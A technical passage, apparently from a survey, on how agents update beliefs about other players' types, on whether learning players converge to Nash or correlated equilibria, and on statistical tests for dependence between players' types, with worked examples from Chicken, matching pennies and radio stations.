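Even when both conditions hold, the sum posterior fails on the pair who never choose the same action. Their types neither overlap nor randomise, so the rule correctly gives each player even odds. But multiplying these beliefs gives every combination a probability of 0.25, including the two that never happen. The mistake here comes from multiplying the beliefs, so any other rule that estimates each player's frequencies correctly and then multiplies them would make it too.

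Albrecht and colleagues therefore propose a correlated posterior, which scores combinations of types:

Pr(θ₂, …, θₙ | H) ∝ P(θ₂, …, θₙ) × Σ [π₂(Hᵗ, a₂ᵗ, θ₂) × … × πₙ(Hᵗ, aₙᵗ, θₙ)],

where the sum runs over past rounds. Within a round, the rule multiplies the players' action probabilities, and then it adds up the results. If the pair has played A and B ten times and B and A ten times, those two combinations have 10 points each and the other two have none. The posterior is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which is the truth.

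By Theorem 3, the correlated posterior approaches any type distribution, correlated or not, under the same conditions on overlap and stochasticity. The rule takes more computation because the number of type combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. It also keeps the weaknesses of addition. Suppose the types of players 2 and 3 still never match, but each type now plays its usual action only 90% of the time. The correlated posterior then approaches about 0.35 for each combination of unequal types and 0.15 for each combination of equal types. An agent using it expects the two players to choose the same action in 37% of rounds, but they do so in 18%.

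The prior never stops affecting the posterior here either. The common-source prior from the venture with two partners puts 0.45 on each combination of equal types and 0.05 on each of the others. If all four combinations occur equally often, and the types neither overlap nor randomise, the correlated posterior returns to 0.45 and 0.05. So a modeller who has thought carefully about the prior does worse in the long run than one who sets a uniform prior.

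The correlated posterior is also the wrong rule for fixed types that share a common source. Under this rule, when both partners cooperate in the first round, the probability that both are As rises to 0.96. If they cooperate again, every combination's score doubles, so the probability stays at 0.96, as it would after a hundred rounds of cooperation. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods from each round and gives 0.997 after the second. For fixed types, a modeller should therefore start from a joint prior over combinations and multiply likelihoods across rounds, as the product posterior does, although none of the three rules does both.

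### Bayes' rule for redrawn types

Addition has no basis in probability theory as a way to combine rounds. All the observed actions happened, so their probabilities should be multiplied, whether types are fixed or redrawn. What changes with redrawn types is the unknown quantity. The modeller is no longer trying to find one combination of types that lasts the whole game, but the distribution Υ from which chance draws a new combination each round. If p(Υ) is the modeller's prior over possible distributions, Bayes' rule gives

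p(Υ | H) ∝ p(Υ) × ∏ [Σ Υ(θ₂, …, θₙ) × π₂(Hᵗ, a₂ᵗ, θ₂) × … × πₙ(Hᵗ, aₙᵗ, θₙ)].

The product runs over rounds. The sum over combinations of types is inside the brackets because the modeller does not know which combination was in play in each round.

The calculation is easy when actions reveal the types, as they do for the pair. A common prior is the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible Υ as equally likely. The estimated probability of each combination is then the number of times it has occurred plus one, divided by the number of rounds plus the number of combinations. After 20 rounds split evenly between the two unequal combinations, each has an estimated probability of (10 + 1)/(20 + 4) = 11/24.

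| After 20 rounds | Each unequal combination | Each equal combination |
|---|---|---|
| Product posterior | undefined | undefined |
| Sum posterior | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlated posterior | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bayesian estimate | 11/24 ≈ 0.458 | 1/24 ≈ 0.042 |
| Truth | 0.5 | 0 |

The correlated posterior is closer to the truth here, but only because it equals the raw frequencies, however few rounds there have been. After a single round in which player 2 plays A and player 3 plays B, it gives that combination a probability of 1. The Bayesian estimate gives it 2/5, and 1/5 to each of the other three combinations. Player 1 loses little from this caution. Suppose player 1 can choose between a safe payment of 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if players 2 and 3 choose the same action. Under the Bayesian estimate, the bet is worth 0.5 before any play and 1/3 after two rounds without a match, so player 1 soon prefers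 the safe payment.

Before play, the uniform Dirichlet prior puts 0.25 on every combination, as a modeller who assumes independence would, but it leaves open whether Υ is a product. A modeller who is certain that Υ is a product and estimates each player's part separately will still put 0.25 on every combination after 20 rounds, even with correct Bayesian updating. Two modellers can therefore make the same forecast for the first round and still draw different conclusions from later play.

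The Bayesian approach also works when types overlap or act randomly. In the earlier example with a type that always plays A and a coin-tosser, all values of p may be equally likely beforehand and types redrawn each round. If player 2 then plays only A, the estimate of p is 0.83 after 10 rounds and 0.98 after 100, while the sum posterior stays at 0.67. For the pair whose types make mistakes 10% of the time, actions match with probability 0.82 − 0.64s, where s is the probability that their types differ. A long record in which they match 18% of the time therefore points to s = 1, the true value. Overlapping types usually have no simple counting formula, so the modeller has to compute the posterior numerically. No rule can distinguish types that always predict the same actions.

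People at the exhibition seemed to keep a type for a few rounds and then change. The formula that Vasal and colleagues use for changing types covers this case if the modeller can estimate how often players switch. Suppose type A players always play A, type B players always play B, and a player switches type after each round with probability 0.2. After seeing an A, the agent is sure that the player was type A in that round and expects another A with probability 0.8. The agent's beliefs never become undefined, and it notices a switch immediately.

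### Rules in recent work on ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a plan beforehand. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes Bayesian updating over a list of types as the field's traditional method, and neural networks that learn to summarise a partner's behaviour as a more recent one. The methods in several papers from 2025 and 2026 still update beliefs over a list of types, usually by multiplying likelihoods.

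Zhu and Lin plan routes for one agent among up to 49 others. They assume independence explicitly, and their formulas contain both the product of beliefs and the product of action probabilities. They update beliefs using the product posterior, except that after each round they raise every probability to the power 1/β and rescale. With β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With β = 2, the latest action counts with exponent 1/2, the one before it with exponent 1/4, and so on, so older actions have less influence. If a type gave probability zero to an observed action, the probability of that type still stays at zero.

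They also assume that the other agents react only to the current state and not to the history, which they call a strong assumption. This assumption weakens the practical case for independent types, which relies on types being able to react to what others have done. In their model, an agent can copy another's earlier move only if the state records it.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) use both multiplication and counting in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. Their language-model agent works with one partner in simulated kitchens and tries to infer which task the partner is currently doing. Within a short window, the agent assumes the task is fixed and multiplies likelihoods. To set its prior for the next window, it counts how often the partner seems to have completed each task and adds one to each count, the same formula that gives 11/24 and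 1/24 for the pair. This suits a partner who sticks with a task for a while and then picks another, although the counts depend on the agent's guesses about what the partner did.

*ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a language model instead of an updating formula to identify a partner's type. The model names the type based on a description of the partner's early behaviour and similar past examples. In three kitchens, it was right 92%, 77% and 96% of the time, compared with 81%, 69% and 58% for PLASTIC, an established method that uses Bayesian updating. Better identification did not always bring higher payoffs. In the second kitchen, PLASTIC averaged 201 and *ReCollab* averaged 182, though scores varied widely between runs. Both studies involve a single partner, so the question of independence between partners does not arise.

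*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming that teammates' types are independent by treating the whole team as the unknown. Each hypothesis is a known team together with the task it is performing, and the agent trains a neural network on past experience to approximate the Bayesian update over these hypotheses. The agent never sees its teammates' actions directly, only partial observations of their surroundings. As with the manager who sees only total output, such evidence can make beliefs about separate teammates dependent, so updating them one by one could give wrong results. A list of whole teams can represent this dependence, and it stays short because it includes only teams the agent has met before. The paper does not address adapting to entirely new teams, which would include new combinations of familiar teammates.

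## What players who learn from play converge to, with and without independent types

The updating rules above are for one agent learning about other players. If all the players learn, each is trying to predict others who are changing their behaviour in response. The outcome matters for the Nash justification of independent types, because if learning reliably led players to a Nash equilibrium, a designer could appeal to that equilibrium without assuming that the players start in it.

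### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider a repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions and has beliefs about the strategies the others will use for the whole game. Each player chooses a best reply to these beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. If every event with positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs, the players' forecasts become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This condition holds, for example, when beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

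A grain of truth limits how often a player can be badly wrong. Suppose player 1 gives prior probability w to player 2's actual strategy. Player 1's forecast averages over all the strategies it considers possible, so it gives any course of play at least w times its true probability. If player 2 has two actions, and player 1's forecast misses the true probability by eₜ in round t, it follows that

expected total of eₜ² ≤ ½ × ln(1/w),

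however long the game lasts. With w = 0.01, the limit is about 2.3, so on average player 1's forecast is off by more than 0.1 in at most 230 rounds.

Kalai and Lehrer say they make two independence assumptions. The players' actual strategies are independent, and each player believes that its opponents' strategies are independent of each other. The second assumption matters because players may never test their beliefs about actions they don't take.

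For example, suppose the duenna can choose between two jobs before the game starts. Chaperoning the lovers pays her 1 in every round they fail, and the other job pays 0.6 a round. She believes the lovers would always go to the same place and that she could never foresee which. She expects 0.5 a round from chaperoning, so she takes the other job and never sees anything that contradicts her belief. But she would not make this choice in any Nash equilibrium in which everyone sees all past actions, because she could earn at least 0.75 a round against lovers who choose independently given the history.

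### Beliefs can converge when play does not

Other results concern players' beliefs rather than their actions. In *Bayesian Learning in Normal Form Games* (1990, published as an article in 1991), Jordan studied players who do not know each other's payoffs but have a common prior about them. In each round, their beliefs determine a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and they revise those beliefs after seeing how everyone played. If the prior is independent across players, their beliefs about play converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one.

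Nyarko's 1998 paper that uses Kuhn's theorem drops the common prior. Players may start with different beliefs, provided that each player's beliefs give positive probability to whatever can really happen to that player, including its own type. The paper keeps the two independence conditions described earlier, one on types and one on strategies given the types. In the limit, the players' beliefs about the future, before they take their own types into account, agree and describe the play of some Nash equilibrium.

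If players care about the future, their strategies may form only a subjective equilibrium, where each player is right about what happens but may be wrong about what would follow an action nobody takes. In this setting, a subjective equilibrium always produces the same course of play as some Nash equilibrium, so an observer cannot tell the two apart.

The coin-tossing example introduced earlier shows how beliefs can reach a Nash equilibrium when actual play does not. Nyarko gives it these payoffs:

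| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players A and B each have a private, endless list of coin tosses. A plays Top on heads and Bottom on tails, while B plays Left on heads and Right on tails. The lists are independent, and the players care only about the current round. Since A cannot see B's list, A always considers Left and Right equally likely and expects a payoff of ½ from either action, so following the list is a best reply. The same holds for B. Their beliefs form the mixed Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

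But in about half the rounds, they play Top and Right or Bottom and Left. Neither pair is a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching alone. This continues forever, because past tosses carry no information about later ones. The beliefs also contain no grain of truth, because A gives B's first n actions probability 2⁻ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

Whether actual play converges here depends on how the modeller describes the players. If each player tosses a coin in every round instead of reading its moves from a list, the record of play looks the same, but the strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Nyarko (1998), in *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that a result about games should not depend on such a choice. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence of actual play does depend on it, while convergence of beliefs does not. A modeller who moves randomness from a player's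 strategy into its type should therefore expect the same forecasts, but some theorems about the strategies may no longer hold.

### Correlated types lead to correlated equilibria

If both players receive the same list, they match in every round and each earns 1. They play (Top, Left) half the time and (Bottom, Right) the other half, which is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The correlation persists however long they play, because every round uses a new entry of the list.

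These types, unlike the fixed types in earlier examples, can reveal their correlation within a single game, because each round shows one more entry from each player's list.

Nyarko (1994), in *Bayesian Learning Leads to Correlated Equilibria in Normal Form Games*, covers the general case in which types may be correlated. Nyarko assumes that players maximise their payoffs given their beliefs, and that any event with probability zero for one player has probability zero for the others. Under these assumptions, the limits of both the players' beliefs and the long-run frequencies of play are correlated equilibria of the game with the players' true types. The argument resembles that of Aumann's theorem.

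The 1994 result covers only players who ignore the future. The inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium compare payoffs within one round, but a patient player may accept a low payoff now in exchange for more later. In 1998, Nyarko wrote that extending the result to patient players was an open question and that it was unclear which version of correlated equilibrium would apply to them.

### Regret matching

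Players can also reach correlated equilibria without types, priors or Bayesian updating. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposes a rule called regret matching.

1. For each other action k, the player works out how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had played k every time it played j. If the answer is positive, it is the player's regret for not having played k. Otherwise the regret is zero.
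2. The player switches to k with probability equal to this regret divided by a fixed number μ.
3. With the remaining probability, the player repeats j. The number μ must be large enough that this probability is always positive.

Consider ten rounds of Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier:

| | Driver 2 yielded | Driver 2 dared |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 yielded | 5 rounds | 1 round |
| Driver 1 dared | 3 rounds | 1 round |

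In the six rounds in which driver 1 yielded, it earned 5 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 32. Daring in those rounds would have earned 5 × 7 = 35, so driver 1's regret is (35 − 32)/10 = 0.3. In the eight rounds in which driver 2 yielded, it earned 5 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 36. Daring would have earned 35, so driver 2 has no regret. If μ = 20 and both drivers yielded in the last round, driver 1 dares in the next round with probability 0.3/20 = 1.5%, and driver 2 is certain to yield again.

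Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if all players follow this rule, the long-run frequencies of the action combinations approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Part of the argument is simple algebra. Let z(a) be the fraction of rounds in which the players chose combination a. Before replacing negative values with zero, player i's regret for playing j instead of k is

Σ z(j, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)],

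where the sum runs over the others' actions. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution for which none of these sums is positive. The frequencies therefore approach the set of correlated equilibria exactly when all regrets go to zero. The difficult part is to prove that the rule makes them do so.

The chance of repeating the last action is essential for convergence. Suppose players A and B from the coin-tossing example start with Top and Right, and both switch whenever another action looks better. They move together to Bottom and Left, then back again, and never match. If each sometimes stays put, one of them will eventually switch alone, and they will match.

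Play can converge to the set of correlated equilibria without becoming correlated, because the set includes every Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, one driver may end up always yielding while the other always dares. The frequencies also need not settle on a single distribution. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium without randomisation or keep leaving the set of correlated equilibria, by ever smaller amounts.

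### How averaging creates correlation

Players who use regret matching randomise separately, so their next actions are independent given the history, as they are for any players with independent types. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that the correlation comes from the history that all players observe, which they call a "natural coordination device".

Let xₜ and yₜ be the probabilities, given the history, that two players choose action A in round t. They both choose A in that round with probability xₜ × yₜ. Over many rounds, the share of rounds in which both choose A approaches the average of xₜ × yₜ. The difference between this and independent play is

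average of (xₜ × yₜ) − (average of xₜ) × (average of yₜ).

This is the covariance of the two probabilities across rounds. It is zero if either probability stays constant, but players who react to the same events often change their probabilities together.

For example, suppose two drivers repeat a three-round cycle in which both yield, then only driver 1 dares, then only driver 2 dares. The history determines each driver's next action, so the actions are trivially independent given the history. But the long-run frequencies of the action pairs form the correlated equilibrium of Chicken described earlier.

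A modeller can reproduce correlated frequencies by giving each driver a single type that follows the cycle or uses regret matching, so these frequencies are not evidence against independent types.

Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version of their rule for players who see neither the payoff table nor anyone else's actions. Each player uses only its own past actions and payoffs, and the frequencies of play still approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players' private records are related even though they share no record, because each player's payoffs depend on what everyone did.

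### Calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, derive the same kind of equilibrium for players who forecast each other's actions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other number. If two players make calibrated forecasts, always choose a best reply for the current round, and break ties in a fixed way, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

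In every round where player 1 chose some action x, x was a best reply to player 1's forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the actual frequencies of player 2's actions in these rounds are an average of those forecasts. An action that is a best reply to each of several forecasts is also a best reply to their average. Player 1 therefore could not have gained by replacing x with another action in all of these rounds, which is what a correlated equilibrium requires.

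Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy given the whole history. In the three-round cycle, suppose driver 1 forecasts that driver 2 will yield with probability 1/2 whenever driver 1 is about to yield, and with probability 1 whenever driver 1 is about to dare. These forecasts are calibrated, and driver 1's actions are best replies to them. But a driver who noticed the cycle would foresee the round in which both yield, and would dare in that round to earn 7 instead of 6. Foster and Vohra use sequences like this to prove that, in almost every game, players with calibrated forecasts can reach any correlated equilibrium.

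This helps explain the different results. Kalai and Lehrer's players forecast accurately given the whole history, and their actions are independent given that history, so best replies lead them to a Nash equilibrium. Calibrated players may miss patterns in the history, and those patterns correlate their actions as the mediator's messages would.

Calibration can guarantee little if players don't break ties the same way every time. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same side, and player 2 wins otherwise. Suppose both players forecast heads with probability 1/2 in every round. They are then indifferent between heads and tails, and both alternate between the two, starting on the same side. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match in every round and player 2 always loses.

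Foster and Vohra show that a player can become calibrated whatever the opponent does, but only if the forecasts are partly random. With more than two players, each one has to forecast the joint distribution of everyone else's actions. Separate forecasts for each opponent would miss any correlation between their actions, as in the earlier example of the bet on two players who never choose the same action.

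In a game devised by Lloyd Shapley, players can gain from the correlation. Each of two players has three actions. In three of the nine combinations only player 1 wins a prize of 1, in three others only player 2 wins, and in the rest neither does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random, and each earns 1/3 on average. In one correlated equilibrium, the six combinations with a winner each have probability 1/6, and each player earns 1/2 on average. Each player still uses each action a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium.

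Similar learning rules exist for games in which chance redraws the types each round. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) proves that such learning leads to coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would do better on average by always playing one fixed action for each of its types. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) notes that earlier work of this kind assumed types were drawn independently, and gives a convergence result for a more general class of games. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) relates several kinds of regret to several kinds of correlated equilibrium.

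Learning can link players' strategies even when their types are independent. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) points out that the learning process can correlate types and strategies without a mediator, for example when players' behaviour moves in cycles.

### When rational players cannot predict each other

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that independent types do not guarantee successful learning. They consider a game of matching pennies, played for prizes, in which each player knows only their own values for the prizes. For instance, if both coins show heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. The players' values are independent random draws, made once before play begins.

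Suppose the players care only about the current round. Player B will randomise only if heads and tails have the same expected payoff, which requires B's forecast of A's play to equal one particular number that depends on B's values. The forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the history, and there are finitely many histories of any given length. The values come from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts equals the required number is zero. B therefore never randomises, and neither does A.

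If both players forecast well, each must be nearly certain of what the other will do. But A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, and would have done so with a good forecast. So in every round, at least one player's forecast must be badly wrong.

Foster and Young extend the argument to players who care about future payoffs but value them less than present ones. Their theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions, then adds small independent random amounts to the payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions.

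The theorem is compatible with Jordan's and Nyarko's results because these concern forecasts averaged over the types an opponent might have. In matching pennies, such a forecast may approach 1/2, the correct average across possible opponents. But the actual opponent plays heads with probability 0 or 1, so the forecast is off by about 0.5 every time. The theorem is also compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's, because these players' beliefs do not contain a grain of truth.

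The grain of truth condition is hard to meet when the opponent is also learning. Foster and Young describe two players who each believe that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each player's best reply is to choose heads with certainty in some rounds and tails with certainty in others, as its forecast changes, so neither follows a strategy that the other considers possible. A designer who lists only simple types for an opponent that learns can likewise leave out the opponent's true strategy.

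### What play reveals about the type distribution

Players may also learn to play a Nash equilibrium without learning the type distribution. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, study games in which chance redraws the types every round. They ask which beliefs players can still hold in the long run, given what they see after each round. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the player observes.

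| What players observe after each round | Long-run beliefs about types | Long-run play |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's types and actions | correct | Nash equilibrium with the correct prior |
| Their own payoffs, if every combination of types and actions gives a different payoff | correct | Nash equilibrium with the correct prior |
| Everyone's actions, if a player's payoff does not depend on the others' types | may be wrong | Nash equilibrium with the correct prior |
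| Nothing about the others | may be wrong | almost anything |

In the third case, players need to forecast only actions, and different beliefs about types can lead to the same forecasts. Correlated play is harder to reconcile with a belief that types are independent, because no such belief fits the play of the pair who never choose the same action.

Independent beliefs can also help a player learn. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a single player is Brave or Timid in each round and chooses In or Out. Out pays 0, and the payoff from In depends on whether chance has drawn L or R:

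| Payoff from In | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 1 | 2 |
| Timid | 2 | −1 |

Chance draws L or R with equal probability, whatever the player's type. The player sees its own payoff but not the draw. When Brave, it always chooses In and learns from its payoffs that L and R are equally likely. If it believes that the draw is independent of its type, it assumes the same odds when Timid, expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 from In, and chooses In. If it allows for dependence, it may believe that chance always draws R when it is Timid. It then stays Out when Timid and never discovers the mistake.

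In the venture with two partners, the independent prior kept player 1 from learning. In both cases, the belief that lasts discourages a player from trying something, so neither independence nor dependence is always safer.

If types are fixed and the same players keep meeting, play can reveal only the types they have. Dekel and colleagues note that many experiments work this way, with one set of types for the whole session.

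As Dekel and colleagues explain, however, random matching makes the types in each match independent even if they were correlated when chance first assigned them. Suppose chance assigns fixed types to 1,000 pairs of people, with one person in each of two roles. Both people are type A in 400 pairs, and both are type B in another 400. In the remaining 200 pairs the types differ, and the person in the first role is an A in half of these. If the original pairs kept playing together, an A would face another A 80% of the time. If each person instead meets a random partner from the other role every round, an A faces another A only half the time, because half the people in each role are As.

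This gives a modeller a reason to assume independent types that does not depend on equilibrium, but only if matching does not depend on type. If type A players tend to seek each other out, or if the same pairs meet repeatedly, the types within a match will be correlated again. The modeller also needs to know how common each type is, since otherwise one player's type is evidence about another's.

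## Testing for dependence and modelling it

To check the assumption that types are independent, a modeller has to compare the model's forecasts with what the players did. Posterior beliefs cannot provide this check, because they only rank the types on the modeller's list against each other. Some type always ranks highest, even if every type on the list is wrong.

### Comparing joint counts with forecasts

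If types are independent, then given the history, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the two players' separate probabilities. A test for two players follows directly:

1. Before each round, use the history so far to forecast each player's action separately.
2. Multiply the two forecasts to get a probability for each pair of actions, and add these up over all rounds. The totals are the counts that independence predicts.
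3. Compare these totals with the number of times each pair occurred.

Suppose players 2 and 3 are the pair who never choose the same action. After 40 rounds, the record might show these counts:

| | Player 3 plays A | Player 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays A | 0 | 20 |
| Player 2 plays B | 20 | 0 |

Each player has played A half the time, and nothing in the history helps to predict when. The separate forecasts are therefore 1/2 in every round, and independence predicts 40 × 1/4 = 10 in each cell. The usual measure of the difference is the chi-squared statistic,

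Σ (observed − predicted)² / predicted = 4 × 10²/10 = 40.

The statistic has one degree of freedom because, once we know how often each player played A, any one cell determines the other three. With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The probability that two independent fair coins never match in 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

A variant works better when the forecasts change from round to round. Let xₜ and yₜ be the forecast probabilities that players 2 and 3 play A in round t. Let eₜ be 1 − xₜ if player 2 does play A and −xₜ otherwise, and define fₜ in the same way for player 3. Then calculate

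Z = Σ eₜfₜ / √(Σ xₜ(1−xₜ)yₜ(1−yₜ)).

If the forecasts are right and the players choose independently given the history, Z is approximately standard normal after many rounds and lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. For the pair, eₜfₜ is −1/4 in every round, so Z = −10/√2.5, or about −6.3. Its square is 40, as before, and the minus sign shows that the players avoid each other.

Testing for correlation between fixed types requires many groups of players, since each group provides only one combination of types. Suppose a modeller watches 40 separate pairs long enough to identify each player's type and finds 18 A-A pairs, 18 B-B pairs, 2 A-B pairs and 2 B-A pairs. The chi-squared statistic is 25.6, which is strong evidence of a common source.

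### Forecasts that leave something out

If the modeller pools rounds with different histories, players who merely react to the same events look correlated, as the copying shops did. Suppose shop 1 still tosses a coin, but shops 2 and 3 each repeat its last price only 90% of the time. These are the average counts over 200 weeks:

| | Both Low | Only shop 2 Low | Only shop 3 Low | Both High | Chi-squared |
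|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 weeks | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 81.9 |
| 100 weeks after shop 1 charged Low | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 weeks after shop 1 charged High | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |

The whole correlation disappears once the modeller sorts the weeks by shop 1's last price.

In practice, a complete history never occurs twice, so the modeller has to sort observations by a summary of it. Albrecht and Stone point out that the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the summary. With three shops and two prices, each week has eight possible outcomes, so the last three weeks have 512. Their survey describes several ways to choose what to include. One compares forecasts based on longer and shorter stretches of recent play, and uses the shortest stretch whose forecasts stay close to those from the longest. If the players react to anything before that stretch, they will still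 look correlated.

Wrong forecasts can also create apparent correlation. Suppose two players independently play A with probability 0.7, but the modeller forecasts 0.5 for both. The average of eₜfₜ is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of zero, and after 400 rounds Z is about 3.2. The modeller should therefore check the forecasts for each player before concluding from a failed test that types are correlated.

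### Play that leaves nothing to test

When a player's next action is certain and the forecast is right, the forecast error eₜ is zero and the round adds nothing to the test. For example, two players who take turns may each be following their own schedule or may be carrying out a joint plan. Both cases produce the same record, so the modeller can tell them apart only if something disrupts the pattern.

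Dependence is also hard to detect when each player's action is nearly certain. Suppose two players each play A 90% of the time and never play B in the same round. Independence predicts that both play B in 1% of rounds. But independent players would go 100 rounds without a joint B 37% of the time, so its absence is clear evidence of correlation only after about 300 rounds.

### Checking one player at a time

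Albrecht and colleagues provide a way to check the forecasts for one player while the game is going on. Their test of a hypothesised type works as follows:

1. For each past round, draw a simulated action using the type's probabilities, given the actual history.
2. Score how well the player's real actions fit the type, score the simulated actions in the same way, and take the difference.
3. Draw many more simulated sequences to learn how large a difference chance would produce.
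4. Reject the type if chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the real one.

By Kuhn's theorem, a modeller can merge all of a player's types, weighted by the current beliefs, into a single type and test that.

Albrecht and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 rounds between players whose action probabilities were random and did not depend on past play. With most combinations of scores, the test gave the right answer nearly all the time. It rejected wrong types less reliably when the players reacted to each other, because a wrong type may differ from the true one only in situations that never arise. Results improved when the agent chose its actions at random, which produced more of these situations.

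This test cannot detect the correlation between players 2 and 3, who never choose the same action. It scores each player using only that player's actions and the probabilities that the type gives for them, so it never compares the two players' actions. The hypothesis that each player tosses a fair coin is correct, so the test gives no grounds for rejecting it.

A modeller can test for dependence between players 2 and 3 by treating them as one player with four actions (AA, AB, BA and BB). Independence then becomes the hypothesis that each action has probability 1/4. One of the three scores that Albrecht and colleagues use is the overlap between the actions' observed and predicted frequencies. After 40 rounds, the pair's overlap is 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 + 0 = 0.5, while simulated play under the hypothesis averages about 0.9. The other two scores do not help here because they depend on differences between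 the probabilities of the actions, and all four probabilities are the same. In the experiment with random players, however, the overlap score was by far the worst when used alone, so a designer might easily leave it out.

With more than two players, testing every pair can miss dependence. If player 1 plays A exactly when players 2 and 3 match, as in the earlier example with fair coins, every pair passes the test, although four of the eight possible combinations never occur. Testing many pairs also makes false alarms more likely. Five players form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of rejecting at least one true hypothesis if all ten were true.

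### Several equilibria or correlated types

Econometricians use the same comparison to learn about players' incentives. For example, de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, study games in which players choose at the same time and each has private information about its own payoff. The researcher sees a large number of separate games. The working-paper version, de Paula and Tang (2011), sets out the model. Each player i chooses action 1 or action 0, and its gain from choosing 1 is

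uᵢ(x) + δᵢ(x) × (number of others who choose 1) − εᵢ,

where x describes conditions that everyone can see, including the researcher, and εᵢ is player i's private information, or type. If δᵢ is positive, player i wants to do what the others do. If it is negative, player i wants to do something else.

De Paula and Tang assume that types are independent given x. In any single equilibrium, the players' actions are then also independent given x. But a game may have several equilibria, and the data may mix games in which players follow different ones. Under these assumptions, actions are correlated given x if and only if the data contain more than one equilibrium. The correlation between a player's action and the number of others who choose 1 has the same sign as δᵢ.

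Suppose two radio stations in each of many similar towns decide whether to air commercials at ten to the hour. In half the towns, each station independently does so with probability 0.8, and in the other half with probability 0.2. Overall, each station airs commercials then in half of the towns, and both do in 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 34% of them, compared with 25% if their choices were independent across the whole sample. De Paula and Tang would conclude that there are two equilibria and that the stations want to coordinate. In real data on commercial breaks, their method showed stronger incentives to coordinate during rush hours and in smaller markets, as the economist Andrew Sweeting had found earlier.

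An example from De Paula and Tang shows that some players' actions may be uncorrelated with the others'. Three players each prefer to act when the others do not. In one equilibrium, player 2 acts with probability 0.78 and player 3 with probability 0.01, and in another these probabilities are swapped. Player 1 acts with probability 0.06 in both. If the two equilibria are equally common, players 2 and 3 both act in 0.8% of games, compared with 15% if their actions were independent. Player 1's actions are unrelated to theirs. De Paula and Tang therefore test each player separately, with a procedure that limits the overall chance of a false alarm.

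The conclusion about equilibria depends on independent types. The stations could produce the same 34% in a single equilibrium if their types were correlated, or if they reacted to local news that the researcher did not record. So a failed test shows that something outside the model links the players, but does not identify it.

More data can narrow down the cause. The 2011 version includes a method for correlated types. It requires groups of games with the same equilibrium, such as one market observed many times. The researcher pairs one player's action in one game with another player's action in a different game from the same group. If types are independent from one game to the next, any correlation in these pairs must come from something that the games in a group share. In the radio example, the researcher could pair station 1's choice on Monday with station 2's choice on Tuesday. If both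 air commercials in 34% of these pairs, the link lasts across days, as a shared equilibrium would. If the figure falls to 25%, the link operates within a single day, as correlated daily types or daily news would. This method doesn't distinguish an equilibrium from other lasting links, such as a consultant who has advised both stations for years. It also fails if the stations react to each other's choices from the day before.

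De Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable implications of multiple equilibria in discrete games with correlated types*, develop this approach further. For games that unfold over time, they also allow for unobserved, lasting differences between games, and derive a test from the number of distinct patterns needed in a mixture to explain the data. Xu (2014), in *Estimation of discrete games with correlated types*, instead looks for observable conditions under which the game has only one equilibrium of a simple form, and estimates the model from those cases, where multiple equilibria cannot explain a correlation in the data.

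### Ways to model the dependence

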